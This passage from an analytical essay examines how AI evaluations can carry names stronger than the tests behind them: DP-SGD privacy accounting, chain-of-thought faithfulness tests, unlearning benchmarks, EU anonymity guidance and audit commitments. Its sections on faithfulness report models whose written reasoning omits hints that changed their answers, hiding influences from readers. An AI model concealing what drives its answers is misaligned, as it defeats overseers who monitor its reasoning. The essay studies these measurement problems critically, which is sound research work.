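Libraries have begun to adopt these methods. Poisson sampling was still in the experimental folder of JAX-Privacy's first official release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of jax-privacy*. By February 2026, McKenna and colleagues had described tools for choosing batches, padding them with dummy records and accounting for a maximum batch size. Google has used the library to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, from scratch.

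In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) write that most practical implementations still shuffle the data but report epsilon as if they had used Poisson subsampling. They also prove that one pass of shuffled training with very little noise cannot give strong privacy against a worst-case attacker. A similar limit applies to Poisson subsampling, so switching to it doesn't remove the conflict between privacy and accuracy.

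Code can also depart from a proof in places other than batch formation. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), Cebere, Erb and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries by running their code on pairs of datasets that differed in one record. They kept the random numbers the same in both runs and checked which internal values changed. They found 13 privacy violations. For example, the MOSTLY AI engine for generating artificial data could apply two noisy calculations to the same column but count only one, so it reported $\varepsilon$ when the true privacy loss was $2\varepsilon$.

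Opacus supports Poisson subsampling but had a different fault. It calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of records, which is supposed to stay secret under the Poisson guarantee. The leak matters mainly for small datasets, but someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier and it was still there. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in the code of JAX-Privacy or TensorFlow Privacy, but that finding doesn't cover a user who feeds these libraries shuffled data and reports the Poisson epsilon.

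Researchers still have no tight way to calculate epsilon for shuffling. Che and Xu call random allocation the leading candidate to replace Poisson subsampling. It assigns each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, independently of the other records. If that number is one, every record is used exactly once per pass, as under shuffling, but batch sizes can vary. Recent analyses put the privacy of random allocation close to that of Poisson subsampling.

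Developers who switch to random allocation may again be tempted to reuse the Poisson formulas. Che and Xu found that some of the older calculations remain valid, but the method behind the most precise accountants, which tracks the whole distribution of privacy loss across steps, does not. Developers can instead use accounting designed for random allocation. If they keep the old accountant, they may again publish an epsilon for a procedure they didn't run, although the error is likely to be much smaller than with shuffling.

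## Faithfulness tests that check consistency

Differential privacy has an exact definition, so researchers can prove that a published epsilon was calculated for a different training procedure from the one used. Several tests of AI explanations are supposed to measure faithfulness, but researchers have no agreed formal definition of it and therefore disagree about whether the tests measure it.

### What a faithful explanation is

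Language models can explain an answer after giving it or write out their reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces people. They imagine a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would rely on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

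If a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful, finding no signs of bias or deception in it is weak evidence that the model is safe. Reading more carefully doesn't help much because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something and seeing how the model responds.

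### Three tests

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word-insertion test, in which researchers add a word to the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. In an example from *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B reads about a carriage pulled by four horses and has to decide whether the horses are scrawny. It first answered that they might or might not be. When the text called the horses "joyous", it answered that they were not scrawny, because they were joyous. This explanation passes because it mentions the added word. If the model had instead said that carriage horses are usually well fed, it would have failed.

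The failure rate depends on how thoroughly researchers search for effective words. In the original study, a program trained to find them revealed unfaithful explanations for up to 46.38% of examples, and adding random insertions raised the maximum to 59.04%.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness with biasing hints. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with a question about the value of 3! (1 × 2 × 3). A model correctly chooses 6 over 3. When the user suggests that the answer is 3, the model writes that 3! = 3 and chooses 3. The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention the user's suggestion.

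Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested faithfulness by changing the model's reasoning. For example, researchers replace "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" with "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and ask for the final answer. If the model still answers 6, it has ignored its stated reasoning, and researchers count that reasoning as unfaithful. Other versions of the test cut the reasoning short or replace it with dots. Another paraphrases it, which should leave the answer unchanged.

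A model that still answers 6 despite a mistake in its reasoning may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning, which researchers can test by removing steps, from whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next.

### The argument for "self-consistency"

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that these tests all measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. Each test compares what a model writes in one situation with what it writes in another, without examining the computation that produced either text. The two researchers consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use some of its parameters to choose an answer and others to write the explanation, and the two might agree only because training rewarded agreement. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the tests to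 a police interrogation, in which a suspect may keep a false story consistent for hours.

They also ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, using 100 examples per task. The table gives the share of explanations that six of the tests counted as faithful on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
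| Inserted words | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Biasing hint | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Reasoning cut short | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Mistake added to reasoning | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Reasoning paraphrased | 47% | 71% | 100% |

Llama 2 7B scores 1% on one faithfulness test and 65% on another. Its chat version scores lower on four of the tests and higher on the other two. GPT-2, a much weaker model, gets extreme scores because the changes made in the tests rarely alter its answers. It therefore fails the tests that require a different answer and passes those that require the same one.

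The conflicting results show that the tests can't all measure the same quantity, but each could still capture part of faithfulness. The figures of 65% and 1% also describe different texts, because the word-insertion test is applied to explanations written after the answer and the other five to reasoning written before it.

Calling self-consistency "necessary" for faithfulness may also be too strong. A model that corrects a planted mistake fails the corruption test, even if its original reasoning was faithful.

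Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. They consider it closer to the model's inner workings than the older tests, but still call it a measure of self-consistency.

### The reply

Siegel and colleagues defend the name "faithfulness". They argue that if adding "joyous" changes the model's probabilities, then its answer depends on that word in that sentence. That dependence is part of how the model reached its answer, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects it. They add that looking inside a model isn't automatically more reliable, since one method meant to detect a model's knowledge from its internal activity often picked up unrelated features.

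They do not defend the original score, however. A model could get a perfect result by repeating the whole input as its explanation, since it would then always mention the inserted word. The original test also counts a change in an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, which can change the model's choice, but ignores one from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues measure the size of the shift instead:

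$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after the insertion. In the horse example, the probability of "not scrawny" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, almost entirely at the expense of "might or might not be", and the shift was 0.70. Their new score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. A high score requires a model to mention influential words and leave out unimportant ones.

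The two scores can rank the same explanations differently. On the original test, Llama 2 70B's failure rate was 24.1% when it explained its answers to common-sense questions and 29.3% when it explained its judgments of sentence pairs. The new score was only 0.083 for the common-sense questions and 0.411 for the sentence pairs. The explanations of the common-sense answers tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the original failure rate to compare the faithfulness of different methods.

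### Two models with the same outputs

Two models, A and B, could respond identically to every possible prompt, including prompts with hints or corrupted reasoning, but reach their answers differently. Asked for 17 × 6, both answer 102 and explain that 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42 and 60 + 42 = 102. Model A calculates the answer this way, while Model B looks it up in a memorised table and has separately learned to write such explanations. The explanation describes A's process but not B's, yet any test that uses only outputs must give both models the same score. This supports Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations are faithful to its internal process.

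Siegel and colleagues could reply that both answers depend on 17 and 6 in the same way, and that the explanation mentions both numbers. If a faithful explanation only has to report what the answer depends on, this explanation is equally faithful for A and B. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some earlier work relied on a stronger assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, A and B reason identically by definition.

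The dispute is therefore about construct validity, and better experiments alone can't settle it. If "reasoning process" means the steps inside the model, all three tests are named after something they don't measure. If it means the factors that determine the answer, the name is defensible for tests that change the input. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, by Pres, Li and colleagues, goes further and treats faithful reasoning as a special case of self-consistency.

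Nobody can test every prompt. Suppose B's table stops at 20 and researchers test only smaller numbers. The two models get the same score, but B fails on 23 × 6. A reader who trusted B's explanation would expect it to get that right, so the difference in internal steps matters even to someone who cares only about the model's answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, ran a similar experiment with real models. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, so that both would deny that Paris is the capital of France, one because Berlin is and the other because London is. A good faithfulness test should score the Berlin explanation higher for the first copy. Choosing at random would be right half the time, and no test did significantly better than that for both models tested on all four tasks. The paraphrasing test came closest, but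 it was right only 51% to 61% of the time. The test that replaces the reasoning with dots was right 82% of the time for one model on fact-checking questions, but only 28% for the other.

Some of these results are harsh partly because of the scoring and the experimental setup. The word-insertion test scored zero throughout, but it gives only a pass or a fail, and Zaman and Srivastava counted a tie as a wrong choice. In the main experiments, they supplied the false facts in the prompt without changing the model's weights, and on one task the models often seemed not to adopt them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that "ground truth" in such comparisons is still tied to particular tasks.

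### A faithfulness score that follows accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also used a simpler score, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. They treated a high share as a sign of unfaithfulness, because the model apparently didn't need the reasoning. In their tests, a model with 13 billion parameters seemed more faithful than smaller or larger ones.

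Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment with three other families of models and found similar patterns in some cases. But some small models tended to choose the same letter whatever the question, which made their answers look independent of their reasoning. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the original score, $U$, by the share of questions, $N$, on which the model chose the same letter after they had shuffled the options:

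$$U_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{U}{N}.$$

The corrected score closely followed accuracy. A linear fit between the two explained 74% of the variation, compared with 2.5% before the correction. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the score may not be a valid measure of faithfulness.

The correction must create some of this relationship. Suppose every question has four options. A model that guesses at random gives the same answer with and without reasoning 25% of the time, and chooses the same letter after shuffling 25% of the time, so its corrected score is 1. A model that is always right gives the same answer 100% of the time but chooses the same letter after only 25% of shuffles, so its score is 4. The original score has a similar problem. Two correct answers always match, so a capable model may look unfaithful just because it can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning.

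Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, uses the same comparison in reverse, counting reasoning as faithful whenever it changes the answer, even if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. On 100 school mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5's faithfulness score rose from 0.270 with one attempt per problem to 0.891 with five, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%.

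The size of the increase is also suspicious. Mehta scores each attempt separately and runs the model with the same settings each time, so the average should hardly depend on the number of attempts. A fault in how the software extracted the answers could produce such a jump. Even without a fault, the result would show only that answers with and without reasoning differed more often. Mehta acknowledges that the test does not show whether the reasoning influenced the answer.

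### Hints given to reasoning models

Recent studies have mostly used hints to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as an answer the user seemed to prefer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young's "faithfulness rate" is the share of these cases in which another model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

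The rate measures how often a model admits to using a planted hint when the hint has apparently changed its answer. It doesn't measure how much of the rest of the reasoning is accurate, or how often the model would admit to an influence that nobody planted. *CRoS* (2026) reports a similar score but limits it to questions that the model answered correctly without the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, so the model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance. These precautions give better evidence that the hint affected the answer, but the score still covers only that hint.

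The result also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways. Searching for set phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases that the search had missed raised it to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, and gave 69.7%. Some models changed places in the ranking:

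| Model | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |

Young attributes the differences mainly to strictness, since a model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. For hints about the user's preferred answer, the combined method found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. But strictness can't explain the result for OLMo, where Claude, supposedly the stricter judge, accepted more cases. Either the combined method missed some real acknowledgements or Claude accepted some false ones. All three methods examine only the written reasoning, so none can confirm that the hint influenced the model in the way the text describes.

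Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier measured a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but they used different prompts, a different version of the model and a different judge. The gap between 39% and 94.8% therefore doesn't show that the model became more honest.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. Any short explanation omits some influences, so it may be incomplete without being false. In their main experiments on three small models, at least 80% of explanations failed the hint test, but many of those passed other faithfulness tests, including more than half for some models.

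Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model, but below 50% for the other two. They interpret this as evidence that the explanations are incomplete. But if each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time, and a person who read only one explanation would still usually see no mention. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

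In another experiment, reasoning could carry part of a hint's effect on the answer without mentioning the hint. This is evidence against the view that such reasoning is only a justification made up afterwards, but it also means that someone checking the reasoning for hidden influences could miss the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

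Which text people can see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither.

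## What reviewers and regulators take from the name

Few people who rely on a safety score have run the test behind it. A reviewer sees a table in a submitted paper, and a regulator may see only someone else's summary. The table and summary often omit the details needed to judge how strong the test was.

### One score from a benchmark to a survey

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, built a benchmark for making language models forget what they know about 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. They say in the abstract that they provide four membership inference attack (MIA) methods and nine kinds of adversarial prompt "to rigorously test unlearning efficacy". In the body of the paper, they explain that they mainly report one of the four, LOSS, which is just the model's loss on a set of passages. Their main results tables give these losses under the heading "MIA Set".

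The heading covers two columns, one for passages about the person to be forgotten and one for unrelated passages. Jin and colleagues treat both kinds as training data, so the tables include no passages from outside it, and no one tests how accurately a passage's membership in the training data can be guessed. They consider it a good result when the loss is much higher on passages about the person than on unrelated ones. This criterion rewards over-unlearning, as MIA-Efficacy does.

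Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model show how little the column can reveal about forgetting. One version of gradient ascent used text about the person that the model had written itself, and the other used Wikipedia text:

| Model | Score on questions about the person | Loss, passages to forget | Loss, unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 226.7 | 230.4 |
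| Gradient ascent, model's own text | 41.9 | 258.6 | 231.0 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 1,640.9 | 766.2 |

The two unlearned models revealed about the same amount in their answers to the questions, which include the adversarial prompts. But the second model's loss on the passages to forget is six times as high as the first's. Gradient ascent is designed to raise this loss, so the column partly measures whether the training worked as intended. A model never trained on text about Stephen King would be unlikely to have such an extreme loss.

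The score is more useful when a method fails. Several methods hardly changed the loss, and Jin and colleagues concluded that unlearning seemed ineffective against membership inference. Their warning is fair, because a model that predicts the passages as well as before has probably not forgotten them.

Later papers describe the score differently. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) identifies it in an appendix as the benchmark's default LOSS metric. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) presents the same loss in its appendix as a test of whether the knowledge "still appears as pretraining members via membership inference attacks", in which a higher score means that the passages look like non-members.

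*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., July 2026) surveys the field and compares five benchmarks in a table. The "Adversarial Evaluation" column shows whether each benchmark tests robustness against attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge. The entry for RWKU is "Yes (MIA)", short for membership inference attack, and the survey explains that a high success rate for such attacks indicates incomplete unlearning. RWKU's main results contain no such rate, though a reader of the survey would reasonably assume that the RWKU team had run an attack and counted its successes.

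The survey's table credits RWKU for its weaker test. The "Yes" is still defensible because the benchmark's nine kinds of adversarial prompt, which include role play and questions in other languages, do try to recover forgotten facts.

Elsewhere in the survey, Shankar and colleagues give the qualifiers that the table omits. They warn that membership inference and similar metrics mainly assess a model's outputs, and that RWKU and three other leading benchmarks use tests that don't adapt to the model. They also report that fine-tuning one unlearned model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Someone who copies only the table into a slide may therefore miss that these benchmarks can't certify forgetting.

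The survey cites RWKU directly, so its wording may not have come from the two papers in between. The four papers show that researchers' descriptions of one score changed, but not that anyone made a bad decision because of that change.

### Familiar headings and peer review

Suppose a reviewer asks for an adversarial test of a new unlearning method, and the researchers add a column headed "MIA". Earlier papers have the same column, so the researchers appear to have met the request, and their results look comparable. The reviewer would have to check the appendix or the code to discover that the column contains a loss or the result of a single threshold, and do the same for every other metric in the table. The researchers also have a reason to keep the familiar test, since a stronger one would make their numbers harder to compare with earlier results.

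Reviewers may rely on a test's name without checking what was run, though this is conjecture. The closest evidence comes from the 13 image-classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated. Some of the original papers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence and still called the evaluation adaptive. Those papers would have satisfied a reviewer who checked only for an evaluation labelled adaptive.

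Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences soon after ICLR 2018, a leading conference, accepted them, and most failed, which shows that acceptance doesn't guarantee that a defence works. The failure rate among accepted papers also depends on what researchers submit, so a high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are bad at spotting weak defences.

In an invented example, researchers submit 100 defences, 90 flawed and 10 sound. Reviewers reject 72 of the flawed ones and 2 of the sound ones, which leaves 18 flawed and 8 sound defences accepted. So 69% of the accepted defences will later fail, even though the reviewers caught four fifths of the flawed ones. Someone who re-tests only the accepted defences can't tell whether the reviewers caught most of the flawed ones or almost none.

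Later failures also can't show that a name misled anyone. Reviewers may have known that an evaluation was weak and accepted the paper for its idea, or the attack that broke the defence may not have existed yet. The 13 defences weren't a random sample, so their failure rate may differ from the rate among all published defences.

Researchers could test the conjecture by giving two groups of reviewers the same paper with a different heading on one column. One group would see "MIA" and the other would see "share of records on the expected side of one loss threshold". The researchers would then count how many reviewers in each group asked for a stronger attack.

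### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong incentive to show that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make national regulators apply the GDPR consistently, published *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 to advise them on assessing such claims. For a model to be considered anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries. Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", meaning any person the data describe.

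The opinion doesn't specify a minimum attack or a passing score. It lists membership inference among several attacks a developer might test, but the list is neither prescriptive nor conclusive. Regulators may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. They have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology.

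These conditions protect every data subject, so a model can fail them because of one exposed person, even if it does well on average. The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It advises regulators to look for the developer's threat model and for reports on who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. A footnote cites the paper by Carlini and colleagues that introduced LiRA, the per-example attack.

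Regulators should also check that the developer built the model as planned, and the EDPB suggests code review reports as evidence. A code review could reveal, for instance, that a developer had shuffled the data but calculated epsilon as if it had used Poisson subsampling.

Summaries of the opinion have left out some of this. *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), a checklist published the same month by the law firm Fox Rothschild, advised companies to "conduct sufficient tests" covering well-known attacks and listed examples, but that item omits the warning about what a passed test can prove. Webinar slides from the EDPB (2025) reduce the passage to the heading "Testing and attack resistance against" and a list of attack names, though the speaker may well have explained the limits aloud. A compliance officer who had only the checklist or the slides might treat the list as boxes to tick,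 though neither document shows that anyone has.

### A population attack offered as evidence

Suppose a hospital trains a small model on the records of 10,000 patients with a particular illness and wants to publish it. The hospital tries a population attack, which applies one loss threshold to every record, and the attack is right 50% of the time. The hospital tells the regulator that the model resists membership inference and is therefore anonymous.

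Now suppose that 50 of the patients have unusual records, which the model has memorised. An attacker who fits a separate rule to each record is right about these patients 95% of the time and about everyone else 50% of the time. The average accuracy of this stronger attack is

$$0.005 \times 0.95 + 0.995 \times 0.5 \approx 0.502.$$

If the hospital tested 4,000 records, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, so it couldn't distinguish 50.2% from guessing. Even a much stronger attack would look harmless on average. But the attacker could learn that particular people were in the training data, and therefore that they have the illness. The likelihood of this is far from insignificant for those 50 patients.

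Under the EDPB's approach, cost affects which means are reasonably likely, so the hospital might reply that nobody would train hundreds of models to attack this one. That argument is weak for a small public model, because the attacker's extra models would need little computation. It would be more convincing if the model were very expensive to train or if only a few employees could use it. Even then, the hospital would have tested only one simple attack, and none that tries to extract the contents of a record.

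A regulator that followed the opinion would ask for more evidence. If it still couldn't confirm that the hospital's measures were effective, it could conclude that the hospital had failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A regulator that knew only the shortened list might see "membership inference" on it and ask for nothing more.

### "Adversarial testing" and "red teaming" in law

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. They must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act doesn't define adversarial testing, but it gives red teaming as an example and allows either the developer's own staff or outsiders to do the work. The state-of-the-art standard rises over time, so a developer would struggle to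 justify using only a list of prompts from 2023. But the standard doesn't specify how many attempts the testers should make or how much they should know about the safeguards.

Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities in testing as skillfully as realistic misusers could. They also agree to test safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and to test more thoroughly the more they rely on those safeguards to justify accepting a risk. The required strength of a test therefore depends on what a realistic attacker could do and on the decision the test supports, though developers still judge the attacker's abilities themselves, at least initially.

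President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. It added that dedicated teams using adversarial methods most often do this work. It did not require an adversary, so running a fixed list of prompts could have met the definition. The order left the details to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

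*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) quotes the order as requiring developers of risky models to "share the results of all red-team safety tests". That wording comes from the White House's fact sheet. The order itself asked for results from "relevant" red-team testing based on the agency's guidance. The quotation therefore makes the duty sound broader than it was and omits the guidance that would have determined how strong the tests had to be.

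Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, also write that regulators rely on red teaming to guard against social harms, although what the practice involves "remains fuzzy". They present this as an observation from related work, not as an empirical finding. The lack of a clear definition makes misunderstanding more likely, but the observation doesn't show that a regulator has mistaken a weak test for a strong one.

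### Audits without a stated depth

"Audit" covers at least as wide a range of work. Annamalai and colleagues audited private training by attacking the procedure and measuring how much it leaked. The EDPB's opinion also mentions "document-based audits", in which the auditor examines a developer's records and analyses and need not attack anything. Jin and colleagues write that they use membership inference to "rigorously audit" what a model retains, although the number they mainly report is a loss.

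The word matters more now that US companies have promised audits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

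The accord originally had no dates. In early December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
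| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance | January 2027 |

The second commitment doesn't specify what the auditor will examine, what access the company will provide or whether anyone will attack the model. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no fixed date to finish. The article's headline suggests a more active role, with companies hiring auditors to "monitor model safety", but the list assigns that job to the internal team.

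"Minimum standards" is also easy to misread. The standards due in January are the companies' own, and they apply to technical safety controls, not to the audits. Companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own standards, two companies could pass after very different tests.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter requirements, but the question in the article's subtitle, who audits the AI auditors, is reasonable. Financial auditors follow published standards, so a reader can find out what an audit of a company's accounts involved. The listed commitments don't mention an equivalent for AI audits.

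Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This is a firmer commitment than the accord's because it is binding and recurs every year, but an audit can be independent and annual without being thorough. An auditor could check only that a developer had followed its published procedures, or could try to break the model's safeguards. Either audit could produce a favourable report, but only the second would test what a determined attacker could do.

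## Reporting rules that would keep names and tests together

Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they are named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A keyword search of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

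| What the researchers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the papers that gave a definition defined a term whose meaning is contested, such as "harmlessness". That is about 37% of all 445 papers. Later in their paper, they give the figure as 47.8% of benchmarks, without saying that it covers only those with a definition.

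The reviewers' judgements were only moderately reliable. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means the two reviewers would give the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also didn't count benchmarks named after stronger tests, and a benchmark can have an accurate name even if nobody has tested its validity.

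Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Developers should define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative test items and disclose the limits of reused data. They should also check whether models have already trained on the test, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. No checklist item mentions an attacker, which is understandable because most of the benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or programming.

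Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 89% used fixed test data and 68% tested only single exchanges with a model. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Nearly all the papers acknowledged some uncertainty, but usually only in a disclaimer.

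Their checklist includes a rule about wording. Researchers should report an "observed rate" or "failure frequency", and use "probability" only for calibrated estimates. One of their examples shows why. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.7% of its requests about violence or extremism. But in a large collection of real conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% and violence or extremism 0.79%. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the topic is gives

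$$0.174 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.0103 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.153 \times 0.0079 \approx 0.0012.$$

The refusal rates are almost the same, but the estimated frequency of harmful answers is more than eight times as high for sexual content. Yu and colleagues calculated these frequencies by multiplying two rates from different sources. They call the results "calibrated", which is generous because calibration usually means checking estimates against outcomes, though they do say that they weren't aiming for precise estimates.

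Five narrower rules would have caught most of the borrowed names in the earlier cases.

### Put the attacker in the label

A metric's label should include the attack, what the attacker knows, how many tries or extra models they get, and how the researchers combined the results. For example, "MIA" might become "one loss threshold, no extra models, average accuracy", and "attack success rate" might become "requests with at least one success in 50 tries". Readers could then see why one team reports 2% and another 64% for the same system, and whether the two rates meet Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for a comparison.

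The rule would also have exposed the problem with the "MIA Set" columns in RWKU. Anyone trying to fill in the attacker's decision rule would have found there wasn't one, because the columns contain only the model's loss.

If a metric involves no attacker, its label should describe what the researchers counted. A "faithfulness rate" could become "switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint". People who disagree about what faithfulness is could still agree that this label is accurate.

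### Print the baseline beside the score

The baseline is the score the same test gives when the effect being measured is absent. For unlearning, it is the retrained model's score. For a membership inference benchmark, it is the score of a classifier that never uses the model. For an elaborate jailbreak, it is the success rate of the plain request with the same number of tries.

A retrained baseline would have shown whether Cheng and colleagues' score of 0.99 meant successful unlearning or over-unlearning. MIA-Efficacy should be close to the baseline, whether the baseline is high or low, so it shouldn't have the upward arrow that many results tables use to show that higher is better.

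### Include a failure the test should find

A positive control shows whether a test can detect the kind of failure it is meant to rule out. Let $p$ be the probability, before testing, that a model has a flaw. Let $d$ be the chance that the test detects the flaw if it exists, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After the model passes, the probability that it has the flaw is

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

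Suppose $p$ is 50% and the test never gives a false alarm. If it detects 90% of flaws, a pass reduces the probability of a flaw to 9%. If it detects only 20%, the probability is still 44%, so the pass is almost worthless. Readers can't tell these two tests apart without an estimate of $d$, which positive controls supply.

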